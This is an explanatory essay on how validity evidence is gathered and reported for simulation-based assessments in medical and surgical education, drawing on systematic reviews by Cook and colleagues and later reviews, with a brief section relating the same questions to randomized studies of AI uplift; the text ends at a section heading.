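# Validity evidence in published research on simulation-based assessment, and in studies of AI uplift

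## What counts as evidence that a simulation-based test is valid?

Simulation-based assessment means judging a person's skill by scoring their performance on an imitation of a real task. The health professions use it heavily. Medical students, nurses and surgeons in training work on mannequins, box trainers (boxes with ports for surgical instruments and a camera inside) or virtual-reality machines, or with actors who play patients, and an examiner or a computer scores their performance. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, give the usual reasons for using simulation: examiners can hold conditions constant across candidates, present rare or dangerous situations on demand, and put no patient at risk.

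In some simulation-based tests, a surgical trainee sutures a cut in a pad of artificial skin while an assessor fills in a checklist that produces a score. *Pilot development with preliminary validation of a skills suturing score* describes one such test, the Essential Suturing Skills score, on which a higher number means worse suturing. Its developers want medical students and junior residents (doctors in specialist training) who score high to practice more before they work on patients. An educator could use the same score for more consequential decisions, such as whether a trainee may close a real wound under supervision, move up a year or be certified by a board to operate alone. In *Virtual reality suturing task as an objective test for robotic experience assessment*, Liss, Kane and colleagues (2015) tried out a suturing exercise at a robotic surgery course, hoping to design an extra,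 objective test for the proctor, the experienced surgeon who watches newcomers operate.

These educators use artificial skin to assess how well trainees can suture living tissue. That skill is the construct, the standard term for the skill or quality that assessors want a score to reflect. Assessors can't observe a construct directly. They see a trainee close one cut on one afternoon, infer the trainee's skill from that, and then use that inference to make a decision. Validity concerns how sound this reasoning is.

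### Validity belongs to a use of scores

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work on testing published by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. People in the field often speak of "a validated simulator", which is misleading because it leaves out the interpretation and the use. Shepard (2016) stresses that the definition treats these two as a single idea, so deciding what the scores mean is not a separate step from deciding what to do with them.

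Cook and Hatala use a medical analogy to show that a test can be suitable for one use and not another. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is highly reliable, and its results correlate strongly with prostate cancer. Yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer, which leads to unnecessary biopsies, and because treating the cancers that screening finds often does not help. The same test is useful, however, for monitoring men who have been treated for prostate cancer, to see whether it returns.

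Cook and Hatala then work through an example much closer to suturing, a checklist for lumbar puncture, in which a doctor passes a needle into the lower spine to draw off fluid. They judge that the published evidence gives reasonably good support for using the checklist to decide whether a first-year resident may attempt a puncture on a real patient with a supervisor standing by. They conclude that the same evidence does not support using it to certify neurologists at the end of their training. For that, a board would need a wider range of simulated patients, stronger correlations with performance on real patients, and proof that the pass mark separates the competent from the incompetent.

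Validity evidence does not "travel" with a tool, as *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* puts it, so a new group of examinees or a new decision requires new evidence. In practice people rely on earlier studies, and Cook and Hatala allow this where the two settings are similar enough. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the stakes. *Conceptualising and classifying validity evidence for simulation* (2009) accepts that some assessments need less rigour than others, and a suturing score used only to assign an hour of extra practice is surely one of them. A reader who sees only the label "validated" can't judge any of this, and learns only that somebody collected evidence, not whether it was favourable.

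### Content, criterion and construct validity

Earlier researchers divided validity into types. A test had content validity if its items were a relevant and representative sample of the tasks in question. It had criterion validity if its scores correlated with a definitive standard, the "true" score. Where no such standard existed, researchers turned to construct validity and checked whether scores behaved as theory predicted, for instance by rising with training or by separating experts from beginners. Suturing has no agreed true score, so researchers with a new suturing test usually had to rely on construct validity.

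Some authors added face validity, the impression that a test looks right. Cook and Hatala would drop the term because it covers either superficial appearances or features that belong under content. Researchers have kept using the older terms, though. In *Construct, content and face validity of the eoSim laparoscopic simulator*, Leijte, Arts and colleagues (2019) set out to validate a keyhole-surgery trainer on complex suturing tasks under these three headings, with novices, residents and experts as participants.

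Dividing validity into types encourages researchers to pick one. Shepard describes the older custom of matching a kind of validity to a kind of test, with content validity reserved for achievement tests, and traces the reforms that rejected it to the 1970s. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed the scheme that replaced this custom, and the *Standards* adopted his scheme in 1999 and again in 2014. Under it, validity is a single judgement about a proposed interpretation and use of test scores. As with a hypothesis, evidence can support or count against this judgement but never prove it. The five-source framework sorts that evidence into content, response process, internal structure, relations with other variables, and consequences.

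### The five sources, at the suturing bench

Content evidence shows that the tasks and scoring rules represent the construct. For the suturing test, a panel of surgeons might list the steps of a sound skin closure and compare them with the checklist. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, which covers a test of setting up a surgical robot, drew on a Delphi process with more than 50 experts from 13 countries. In a Delphi process, experts answer successive rounds of a questionnaire until their answers converge. A checklist with no item on whether the knot holds misses part of the skill, a problem called construct underrepresentation. If a virtual-reality version rewards people who are used to game controllers, scores differ for reasons unrelated to suturing, which psychometricians call construct-irrelevant variance.

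Response-process evidence concerns what examinees and raters do and think, and whether it fits the construct being tested. An investigator could ask assessors to think aloud as they mark a video of a trainee. This might reveal that an assessor gave a low mark for "tissue handling" because the trainee was slow, in which case the mark reflects speed rather than tissue handling. Response-process evidence also includes rater training, the quality of the recordings and precautions against cheating, because these affect whether the written record reflects the performance.

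Evidence of internal structure comes from the scores themselves and how the parts of a test relate to one another. Researchers may examine whether scores on items meant to go together rise and fall together, or how hard each item is. Most often they report reliability, the reproducibility of scores across raters, items, tasks or occasions. For example, two surgeons score the same video independently and the investigator computes how closely they agree, or a trainee closes three suture pads on three days and the investigator checks whether her scores hold steady. Agreement between raters doesn't show that a trainee's scores are stable across occasions, nor does stability show that raters agree. Reliability also tends to drop when examinees are much alike, so a figure from a mixed group of students and consultants may overstate the reliability of a test that a hospital will use only on second-year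 residents.

Relations with other variables are evidence of validity when scores correlate, or don't correlate, with other measures or traits as theory predicts. Trainees' suturing scores might correlate with their scores on a second suturing test, their years of experience, or how well their patients' wounds heal. The scores should have little correlation with knowledge of pharmacology, and finding none would also be evidence.

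Consequences evidence concerns the good and bad effects of an assessment and of the decisions based on it. Examples include whether trainees who are sent back for practice suture better afterwards, whether patients have fewer complications, and whether students preparing for the test rehearse the checklist at the expense of everything else. This evidence also covers the soundness of the pass mark. A common way to set one is the contrasting groups' method, in which novices and practitioners take the test and the mark is put where their score distributions cross. In *Using a novel virtual-reality simulator to assess performance in lumbar puncture*, this produced a pass mark of 16 points, at which 22 of 73 novices (30%) passed and 5 of 19 experienced physicians failed. Whether such error rates are tolerable depends on the decision. If a pass means an attempt under supervision, a novice who passes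 wrongly does limited harm, but if it means working alone, a 30% pass rate among novices is alarming. Some theorists would exclude consequences from the concept of validity, and according to *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*, researchers have explored this source of evidence less than any other.

### Expert–novice comparisons and outcome evidence

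The heading "relations with other variables" covers findings of very unequal value as evidence, and lumping them together causes much confusion. The most common is the expert–novice comparison, which tests whether more experienced people score better. The Essential Suturing Skills developers ran one, using a test on which lower scores are better. Their 62 fourth-year medical students had a mean score of 9.15 before training and 6.29 after 30 hours of it. Six surgical residents tended to do a little better than the trained students, and eight surgeons did better than everyone else. This is the pattern one would hope for, but the comparison involved no patients.

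Outcome evidence is the part of relations with other variables that links scores to performance or results in real practice. *Capturing relationships between suturing sub-skills to improve automatic suturing assessment* compared surgeons' scores on virtual reality suturing tasks with whether their own patients regained continence within three months of robot-assisted prostate removal. The results were mixed. Scores from human raters were significantly associated with recovery in only one domain of skill. Scores from an automated system were significantly associated with recovery in three domains, but the estimated ratios fell on both sides of 1 (1.868 for one domain, 0.538 for another), which is hard to explain if better suturing simply brings faster recovery. Still, a study like this could have shown that simulator scores are unrelated to patient outcomes, which a comparison of students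 with surgeons could not.

Cook and Hatala give the example of a hypothetical test that is meant to measure suturing but measures only sterile technique. Senior surgeons would score much higher on it than medical students, because they are better at both skills, and the test's makers might well take this as evidence that the test measures suturing. Comparing surgeons' scores with how well their sutures hold up in patients would be much more likely to expose the mistake.

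Some findings fit neither description. In a study by its developers, scores on the robot set-up test agreed modestly with an established rating of robotic skill on basic tasks, which links one test to another. Liss and colleagues correlated simulator scores with the number of robotic operations each surgeon had done. That number measures experience, not how well the operations went, so the correlation is a finer-grained expert–novice comparison and doesn't link scores to performance in real practice.

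### Kane's four inferences

A list of five sources gives little guidance on which evidence matters most for a given test. A researcher can work down the list, collect whatever is easiest to get, and stop. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, proposed a method to address this. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* dates the method to a 1990 essay and describes its two steps. Assessors first write down the interpretation and use they have in mind, with every inference that leads from the observed performance to the decision. Kane calls this the interpretation-use argument. The assessors then weigh the evidence for each inference. The result is a validity argument, a stated chain of reasoning from performance to interpretation and decision that makes the weak inferences easy to see.

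The chain has four inferences. Scoring goes from the trainee's performance to a number. Generalization goes from that number to how she would do across all the suturing tasks and raters the test might have used. Extrapolation goes from the test setting to real patients. The last inference, which Kane calls implications or decision, goes from her real-life skill to an action such as letting her operate. Each can fail while the others hold. An assessor might record every stitch accurately, on many suturing pads and with perfect agreement between raters, and still learn nothing about how she would suture bleeding, moving tissue.

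| Inference | What it assumes about the suturing trainee | Sources of evidence that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The checklist mark captures what she did on the pad | Response process; content (wording of items, scoring rules) |
| Generalization | She would score much the same with other pads, wounds and raters | Internal structure, chiefly reliability; content (sampling of tasks) |
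| Extrapolation | Good suturing on the simulator goes with good suturing on patients | Relations with other variables, above all outcome evidence; content (realism of the task) |
| Implications or decision | Acting on the score does more good than harm | Consequences |

*Bridging Validity Frameworks in Assessment* proposes an alignment of this general kind between Messick's sources and Kane's inferences. The two schemes match only loosely. Content evidence appears in three rows, and Cook and Hatala class factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items vary together, as internal structure when they describe the five sources but as extrapolation when they describe Kane's framework. They advise newcomers not to match the two schemes, and to think through the stages of an assessment from scratch. *The interpretation-use argument* reports the complaint that Kane's approach is too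 flexible to be practical, but defends it as well suited to the wide range of tests in the health professions.

Readers of validation studies can use the five sources to draw up an evidence profile, which summarizes the kinds of validity evidence a test has and how strong each is. Kane's chain helps them see which gap in the profile matters for a particular decision. For example, the developers of the robot set-up test regard the expert consensus on content as established and the response process as supported. They regard extrapolation as only partly supported and the decision inference as the least developed of the four, and conclude that the test is fit for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting surgeons. Strong evidence early in the chain cannot make up for weak evidence later. Cook and Hatala state that abundant evidence of reliability does not reduce the need for evidence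 on content, relations with other variables, and consequences.

### Human uplift studies

A human uplift study, usually a randomized trial, measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Investigators give one group the system, have a comparison group work without it, and call the difference in performance uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. Organisations also use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, whereas the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it to refer to what bad actors could do with AI systems in the real world.

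Studies of AI misuse face the same difficulty as surgical educators, because their outcome measure is also a score on a simulated task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomized 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, and assessors who did not know the participants' groups judged each task against a fixed criterion of success. People who worry about such results are concerned with what a malicious person could do outside the study, much as a surgeon is concerned with a future patient. Randomization helps establish whether access to AI caused a difference in scores, but not what the scores mean, which Paskov and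 colleagues treat as a logically prior question. One of the experts they interviewed, who was designing a cybersecurity study, said of its laboratory tasks: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

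## What did the largest reviews of medical simulation studies find?

David Cook of the Mayo Clinic, Rose Hatala and three colleagues wrote two linked reviews of studies that set out to validate simulation-based tests in health education. *Technology-enhanced simulation to assess health professionals* (2013) covers 417 studies and records which of the five sources of evidence each one contained. *What counts as validity evidence?* (Cook, Zendejas and colleagues, 2013) looks more closely at the 217 studies that had evidence from at least two sources, and records the data behind each source.

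The reviewers searched MEDLINE, ERIC, Scopus and other databases for work published in any language up to May 2011. Of 10,911 potentially relevant articles, 417 met their criteria. Each study had the stated aim of evaluating a tool for assessing health professionals or students, and the tool involved technology-enhanced simulation, meaning a device that the learner physically handles to imitate part of clinical care. This includes mannequins, box trainers and virtual-reality machines, but not tests that rely on actors alone. Two reviewers coded each study independently and resolved disagreements by consensus.

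Most of the 217 studies in the detailed review were small. Together they enrolled 11,519 people, but the median study had 32 participants, and only 43 studies involved more than one institution. Surgery was the most common subject, with 63 studies of minimally invasive surgery and 51 of other operations. Only 20 studies included nurses or nursing students.

Study size affects which kinds of evidence investigators can get. With 32 participants, an observed correlation of 0.5 between simulator scores and another measure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. But a comparison of two groups of 16 has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, and beginners and experienced surgeons may well differ by more than that.

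The totals in *What counts as validity evidence?* show a wide gap between three common sources and two rare ones.

| Source of evidence | Studies, out of 217 | Commonest form |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with other variables | 204 (94%) | Scores related to a learner characteristic, usually training level (168) |
| Internal structure | 165 (76%) | Inter-rater reliability (117) |
| Content | 137 (63%) | Expert panel or expert review (79) |
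| Consequences | 20 (9%) | A reasoned method for setting the pass mark (14) |
| Response process | 13 (6%) | Analysis of why raters disagreed or made errors (5) |

Studies had about two and a half sources of validity evidence on average, nearly always from the top three rows. Cook and colleagues counted any evidence of a given kind that investigators presented, without judging how strong it was or whether it favoured the test. Some of it was unfavourable; in 11 studies, for instance, the content evidence included a serious mismatch between the test and the construct.

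### The data behind each source

Relations with other variables look like the best-supported source of validity evidence, but most of the 204 studies that reported them (168) related scores to a characteristic of the learners. Usually this was their general level of training (147 studies), as when experienced surgeons and first-year residents take the same test. In 33 studies it was training in the particular task. For example, investigators might compare fourth-year medical students who had practiced the task with classmates who had not. Only 102 studies compared simulator scores with a separate measure of performance. The other 102 therefore relied on learner characteristics alone, which Cook and colleagues regard as weak evidence.

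In 60 studies, the separate measure was another score from the same simulator. LeBlanc and colleagues (2009), whom the reviewers quote, scored residents' and medical students' technical skills with both a checklist and a global rating. The two correlated strongly (r = 0.76), but they were two ways of marking the same performance. More informatively, LeBlanc and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.06) between technical and communication scores, and they took this to mean that the two skills vary independently. Other investigators compared simulator scores with a written, oral or computer-based examination (23 studies), or with performance on a different simulator or with an actor playing a patient (15 studies).

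Although 94% of the 217 studies had evidence on relations with other variables, few had outcome evidence. Eleven studies linked simulator scores to performance with real patients within a month of the test, and six linked them to patient care a month or more later. The published totals imply that at most three studies are in both groups, so between 14 and 17 studies (6% to 8%) had any outcome evidence.

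Evidence of internal structure was similarly concentrated. Of the 165 studies that reported it, 153 reported reliability, and 117 checked whether different raters gave similar scores. Far fewer examined whether scores would stay similar if the test were slightly different: 46 measured consistency across items, 40 across stations or tasks, and 19 across repeated testing. Fifteen studies used generalizability theory, which estimates how much scores vary with raters, tasks and items in a single analysis, and two used factor analysis. In Kane's terms, most investigators had examined one small part of the generalization inference, the part that concerns raters.

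Content evidence came mostly from expert panels (79 studies), adapting a previously validated instrument (40), and pilot testing followed by revision (34). Only 20 studies described a theory or blueprint behind the choice of test items. The reviewers counted only new content evidence, not citations of earlier work on the same instrument.

Cook and colleagues were equally strict about response process. Several investigators mentioned training their raters, but training may not work, so the reviewers wanted evidence that it had. Thirteen studies reported evidence of response process. One gave evidence that rater training had worked, five traced the causes of rater errors or disagreements, six dealt with data security or faulty video recording, and one justified combining different measurements into a single score. The reviewers had expected to find studies in which raters thought aloud while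 marking, because theorists discuss the technique, but they found none. They also added a category for each new kind of evidence they met, and the final list has no category for what examinees were thinking, so apparently none of the 217 studies had looked into it.

Of the 20 studies that reported evidence of consequences, 14 gave the method for setting the pass mark. Six of these used an established procedure, such as the Angoff method, in which experts estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each item. The other eight described their own method, such as using experienced surgeons' performance as the benchmark. Three more compared the number of people who passed with the number expected to pass, and one considered whether an unexpected pattern of differences between learner groups meant the scores were invalid. Only two examined an anticipated impact of the testing on students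 or patients, and none reported an unanticipated one.

Unjustified pass marks were more common than justified ones. In 13 cases, investigators applied a mark without saying where it came from. In three, they said only that a group had agreed on it, and in another three they borrowed it from earlier work without checking that it suited the new setting. These 19 marks did not count as consequences evidence.

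### How investigators reasoned from their data

Six of the 217 studies cited the five-source framework, none cited Kane's, and 51 cited no framework. Another 75 used the older division into content, criterion and construct validity. A further 76 used something narrower, most often construct validity alone (48 studies), which nearly always meant a difference in scores between levels of training. The remaining nine used only reliability. The search had no starting date, so some of these studies may predate the 1999 *Standards* and could not have followed them. Cook and colleagues suspect that many authors did not know of the five-source framework.

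However, an investigator can reason well without citing a framework, so the reviewers also looked for the steps of a validity argument. Most studies had the early steps. In 187, the investigators named the construct they wanted to measure, and in 139 they explained, before presenting results, how the evidence would connect performance to that construct. In 100 of these 139, the plan included showing that scores differed between trainees at different levels.

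Most studies omitted the last step, which is to explain how an interpretation of the scores could be used to make decisions. Only 11 studies explained this beforehand, or 41 if explanations given after the results are included. Lee Cronbach, a measurement theorist whom Cook and colleagues quote, criticized such unplanned validation in 1988 as "sheer exploratory empiricism". He wanted researchers to state their ideas explicitly and then devise deliberate challenges to them.

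When investigators don't say what decision their assessment is meant to inform, readers can't judge whether the rest of the evidence is enough. The investigators may have had none in mind.

The way the studies were conducted may also have biased many of them. For the broad review, Cook and his co-workers assessed the 217 stronger studies for risk of bias. They rated the risk from selective sampling as high or unclear in 192 studies, and the risk from test procedures as high or unclear in 132. Results can be biased if, say, investigators recruit only complete beginners and senior surgeons, or if raters know which participants are the surgeons. "Unclear" includes studies whose reports left out the necessary details, so the 192 studies did not all necessarily have biased samples. But only 25 of the 217 gave readers good reason to trust the sampling.

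### The 200 excluded studies

All these percentages describe only studies with validity evidence from at least two sources. Cook and colleagues left 200 of the 417 studies out of the detailed review: 181 that had evidence from only one source, and 19 that had none, even though their stated goal was to evaluate an assessment. They did this to get a richer collection of examples, and they warn that their figures overstate how common each source is in general. When a study tested several instruments, they also coded only the best-supported one, which raises the figures further.

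Comparing the two reviews gives an estimate of the size of the first effect. In the broad review, 306 of the 417 studies related scores to trainees' experience. The closest category in the detailed review, studies linking scores to a learner characteristic, contains 168. If the two categories match, the other 138 studies must be among the 181 excluded studies with a single source of evidence, because the remaining 19 excluded studies had none. About three-quarters of the single-source studies would then have offered an expert–novice comparison and no other source of evidence.

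The remaining 43 single-source studies had some other kind of evidence, so the share of all 417 studies with each source is known only within a range. For response process, the total is the 13 studies already counted (3%) if none of the 43 had such evidence, and 56 (13%) if all of them did. The same arithmetic puts consequences evidence between 5% and 15%.

| Source of evidence | Share of the 217 stronger studies | Possible share of all 417 |
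|---|---|---|
| Relations with other variables | 94% | 82–92% |
| Internal structure | 76% | 40–50% |
| Content | 63% | 33–43% |
| Consequences | 9% | 5–15% |
| Response process | 6% | 3–13% |

The upper limits cannot all be correct, because each of the 43 studies had only one source. For response-process evidence to be as common in the whole field as it was among the 217 studies, 12 of the 43 would have to have reported it and nothing else. That seems unlikely, since only 13 of the 217 reported it. The true figures for both rare sources are therefore probably near the bottom of their ranges.

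The calculation assumes that the two papers sorted studies in the same way. The category of 168 includes a few studies of other traits, such as experience with video games. If the broad review did not count these as trainee experience, the 138 would rise to 141 at most and the upper limits would fall by less than a percentage point. A larger mismatch would move the limits further. The lower limits for the four sources other than relations with other variables don't depend on this assumption, since they use only the studies that the reviewers counted directly.

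The 217 stronger studies differed most from the whole field in how often they had evidence on internal structure, such as reliability. Three-quarters of them had it, compared with at most half of the field. The 217 fit the familiar picture of a validation study well, with both an expert–novice difference and good reliability, but a large share of the field had only the expert–novice difference.

This method can't produce a similar range for outcome evidence. Outcome evidence and expert–novice comparisons fall under the same heading, so a study with only those two kinds of evidence counts as a single-source study. Some of the 138 may also have included patient data.

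### Why the coders agreed on 95% of studies and still had a low coefficient

Low agreement between the two reviewers also weakens the response-process count. When they independently judged whether a study had any evidence of this kind, they gave the same answer 95% of the time, but their intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.34. For the more common sources of evidence, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.91.

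The two numbers are compatible because nearly every study lacked the evidence. If two reviewers each found response-process evidence in 8 of 217 studies but agreed on only 3 of them, they would disagree about 10 studies and agree about the other 207, or just over 95%. Two people who each picked 8 studies at random would still agree on about 93%, because most studies would get a "no" from both. The reviewers therefore did better than chance by about 2.5 percentage points out of a possible 7, or 0.35 of the possible improvement. An intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between studies with the total variation, including that between reviewers, gives nearly the same value for yes-or-no judgements like these.

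These votes are invented, but they come close to both published figures. In this example the reviewers agree that most studies lack response-process evidence but disagree about most of the studies that might have it, which is why the 95% figure is not reassuring. Cook and colleagues suggest several causes for their low coefficient: authors rarely labelled such evidence as response process, the definitions may have been imprecise, and the coders may have had too few training examples.

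The count of 13 is therefore less certain than the 204 or the 165, even though the reviewers discussed every disagreement before settling on it. Only a very large error would change the conclusion. Even if the reviewers had missed as many studies as they found, the total would be only 12% of the stronger studies. Later reviews show that changing the rule for what counts can affect the result more than coders' mistakes do.

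### Earlier reviews outside simulation

Cook had seen the same pattern before, in assessments of clinical teaching. Beckman, Cook and Mandrekar (2005), in *What is the validity evidence for assessments of clinical teaching?*, reviewed 22 articles on instruments that measure how well doctors teach, and rated the evidence in each article for each source of validity evidence. A later review that borrowed their method, *Instruments for the assessment of disaster management among healthcare professionals*, lists the possible ratings as N, 0, 1 or 2. With a top rating of 2, the maximum total for each source was 44 points. The totals were 32 for internal structure, 27 for content, 9 for relations with other variables, and 2 each for consequences and response process.

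Cook and colleagues report that none of the 22 articles had strong evidence on either of the last two sources, so the 2 points for each must come from two articles with weaker evidence. Beckman and colleagues also found poor agreement between raters on these two sources, which they attributed to the scarcity of evidence. That explanation is consistent with the arithmetic above.

Evidence of relations with other variables fared much worse in their review than in the reviews of simulation, partly because their review rated the strength of the evidence, a harder standard to meet than the simulation reviews' count of any evidence at all. Convenience may also explain some of the difference. An investigator can test a surgical department's students, residents and consultants in a week, but doctors who teach are harder to divide into novices and experts. Cook and colleagues likewise suspect that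 convenience explains much of what simulation researchers reported, and they caution against treating the most common kinds of evidence as the best practice.

Kogan, Holmboe and Hauer (2009), in *Tools for direct observation and assessment of clinical skills of medical trainees*, reviewed assessments in which a supervisor watches a trainee with an actual patient. They excluded tools used only in simulated settings and tools for surgical or procedural skills, so their subject hardly overlaps with that of the simulation reviews. They found 55 tools in 85 studies, and only 11 of the tools had evidence on both internal structure and relations with other variables. Studies described rater training for 26 tools, but by Cook's count only one of the 55 had any other evidence on response process. Investigators who measured the effects of using a tool most often asked trainees or observers for their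 opinion of it. They objectively measured a change in trainees' knowledge or skills in only five cases.

Validity evidence was scarce even in Kogan's review, where assessors watched real patient care. The difficulty of following trainees from the simulator to the clinic therefore can't fully explain the scarcity. For instance, researchers in both settings seldom asked raters to explain their marks, although doing so requires no patients.

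Cook and colleagues report that across these two reviews and a third, on continuing medical education, 34–55% of studies had content evidence and 40–74% had evidence on internal structure. The 217 simulation studies look somewhat better than those earlier studies, but the estimates for all 417 studies, 33–43% for content and 40–50% for internal structure, do not. Each review used its own coding rules, so small differences mean little. Evidence on relations with other variables was present in 5–64% of studies in the earlier reviews and at least 82% in simulation, a difference too large for coding rules alone to explain. Most of this evidence in the simulation studies came from comparing people at different levels of training.

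## Has reporting improved since 2011?

Cook and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2011, and surgeons have tried to validate many more simulation-based tests since then. A later systematic review of surgical simulation, covering January 2008 to July 2017, found 498 studies with 18,312 participants. The number of studies per year more than doubled, from about 30 in 2008–2010 to between 70 and 90 in 2014–2016. The average study was small, with about 37 participants.

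Only 6.6% of the 498 studies, or about 33, used the five-source framework. Most relied on outdated ideas such as face validity. Cook and colleagues had found 3% among their 217 stronger studies, so use of the framework may have doubled. The comparison is loose, because the two reviews overlap by more than three years and the earlier one covered all the health professions.

### Frameworks cited and evidence collected

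The 6.6% figure describes how investigators framed their work, not what evidence they collected. In Cook and colleagues' sample, at least seven studies collected response-process evidence without citing the framework, and at least 14 did the same with consequences evidence.

The contrast is larger in physical therapy. *Educational assessments in entry-level physical therapy education* (Tappan, Holland and Roth, 2026) reviewed 139 studies of 92 tests for physical therapy students. Forty of the tests used simulation. Only seven studies (5%) used Messick's framework, Kane's or the *Standards*, even though the reviewers tried to infer a framework from the wording when a study named none. Yet 43 studies (31%) had some response-process evidence and 36 (26%) some consequences evidence.

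Investigators can also follow the framework and add little evidence. *Validating the virtual*, a study of an ultrasound simulator for ear, nose and throat doctors, has an entry for each of the five sources. Under response process, it describes the standardized instructions participants received about the simulator and its tasks. Such instructions make a test fairer, but they don't show what participants were doing or thinking as they scanned. *Simulation-based assessment of upper abdominal ultrasound skills* has an entry under the same heading, so a tally of headings would give the two studies equal credit, but its investigators examined how participants interacted with the test and how they perceived its format.

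Surgeons have some reasons for keeping the older terms. Hughes, Fennelly and colleagues (2022), in *The Validation of Surgical Simulators*, observe that separate types of validity suit experiments, because an investigator can set out to prove or disprove each one. They also suspect that surgeons would have struggled to supply the evidence the newer framework requires for the many simulators that now exist. They warn that nobody may ever collect that evidence if the framework's complexity puts investigators off. As a compromise, they accept either vocabulary as long as authors define and justify their terms.

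The physical therapy studies partly support this position, since many investigators collected evidence from the rarer sources while using the old vocabulary or none. But under the narrow surgical reading of "construct validity", an investigator need only show that consultants outscore residents. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2010 review of 47 validation studies in keyhole surgery. All 47 used the older types of validity, and 75% examined construct validity.

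### Reviews that grade the evidence

Several later reviewers graded the evidence for each source, which shows what investigators collected better than a count of citations does. Two of the reviews use versions of a scale that Ghaderi and colleagues introduced in *Technical skills assessment toolbox* (2015), a review of tools for 35 surgical skills and procedures. Reviewers give a test 0 to 3 points for each of the five sources, for a maximum of 15.

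Tappan and colleagues print the criteria for each level of their adapted scale, and a score above 0 can reflect very little evidence. For relations with other variables, a test earns 1 point if scores rise with training level, and 3 points if scores correlate, or fail to correlate, with other measures as theory predicts. For response process, speculation about what learners were thinking earns 1 point. Earning 3 points requires several kinds of data, for instance on examinees' thought processes or on halo error, which occurs when a rater's general impression of a trainee influences every mark. For consequences, a survey of users' opinions earns 1 point.

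Li, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Evidence for Procedure-specific Competence Assessment Tools in Orthopaedic Surgery*, scored the validity evidence for 24 checklists, each for a particular bone or joint operation. Totals ranged from 1 to 9 out of 15 and averaged less than 6. Scores were highest for content. Half of the checklists scored 0 for response process, and 15 scored 0 for consequences.

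Investigators tested six of these tools on real operations, live or recorded, and the other 18 only in simulation, on cadavers, models or virtual-reality machines. Only seven of those 18 scored any points for response process, and only one of the seven scored more than one point. The highest total went to a checklist for keyhole shoulder surgery, which investigators had tested on six residents in the operating room. The scale does not account for the number of participants.

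Response process ranked first in two other reviews. *Current status of simulation-based training tools in general surgery* (2022) covers 97 articles from 2000 to 2020 and counts the models or training courses that reached the highest rating for each source of validity evidence: 48 for response process, 40 for relations with other variables, 30 for content, 10 for consequences and 5 for internal structure. Internal structure, which ranked last here, was the second most common source in the review by Cook and colleagues.

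In *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair*, Jaworski, Ochman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 publications from 2016 to 2026 on simulators for an operation that closes a gap in an infant's upper lip. They used a scale adapted from Beckman's: N for no evidence they could assess, 0 for evidence against the intended interpretation, 1 for limited support and 2 for strong support. Nineteen publications had supporting evidence from response process, 13 from content, five from relations with other variables and four from internal structure. None had evidence of consequences.

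The table compares the figures from Cook and colleagues with those from the reviews whose results can be expressed as percentages. It omits the general surgery review because that review's abstract does not give the total number of models and courses.

| Review | What the percentages describe | Content | Response process | Internal structure | Relations with other variables | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
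| Cook and colleagues | 217 studies with at least two sources | 63% | 6% | 76% | 94% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues | 24 tools; score of 1 or more | 100% | 50% | 79% | 88% | 38% |
| Tappan and colleagues | 139 studies; any evidence | 56% | 31% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| Jaworski and colleagues | 24 publications; rating of 1 or 2 | 54% | 79% | 17% | 21% | 0% |

Response-process evidence appears to have gone from rare to the most common kind, probably mostly because of what the reviewers agreed to count as such evidence. Cook and colleagues looked only at stronger studies, but that can't explain the difference, because at most 13% of all 417 of their studies reported response-process evidence.

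### Strict and lenient coding rules

Cook and colleagues counted rater training only if investigators had data on its effect, whereas Jaworski and colleagues gave credit for precautions without requiring such data. Of the 19 publications, 14 received a rating of 1, most often for standardizing part of the testing or scoring. The other five received a rating of 2 for stronger safeguards, such as blinded independent rating, standardized scoring of videos, or formal calibration, in which raters practice until they apply the scale the same way.

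Li and colleagues were lenient too. They accepted pilot testing (seven tools), rater training (four), participants' familiarity with the tool (three) and a qualitative analysis of thought processes (one) as response-process evidence for their 24 tools. Cook and colleagues counted pilot testing as content evidence. If none of the four tools with rater training came with data on the training's effect, the stricter rule might leave only the tool with the thought-process analysis. The share of tools with response-process evidence would then be 4% instead of 50%, close to the 6% that Cook and colleagues found.

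The physical therapy figure is harder to recode. About half of the 43 studies with response-process evidence had asked raters or examinees what they thought of the assessment process. Their answers are data and more than a precaution, but a rater who finds a form clear can still rate the wrong quality.

Both rules are defensible. Cook and Hatala list rater training and quality control among their examples of response-process evidence, so a lenient reviewer can cite a respectable definition. The lenient rule also makes sense because scores from trained raters who don't know whom they are watching deserve more trust than scores from a trainee's own supervisor. The argument for the strict rule is that such precautions are only a reason to hope that raters will judge the right thing, and evidence requires checking whether they did.

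In their cleft lip review, Jaworski and colleagues describe a study in which Rogers-Vizena and her co-workers filmed 26 residents and fellows repairing a simulated lip, and blinded raters scored the videos. Consistency between raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 on a checklist written for this operation but 0.29 on a general scale of surgical technique (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.60). Perhaps the raters understood the general scale differently, or perhaps the trainees were too alike on it to tell apart. Blinding protects against favouritism but doesn't show which of these happened. Finding out would require going back to the videos and asking the raters about their marks.

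### One study and one field under both rules

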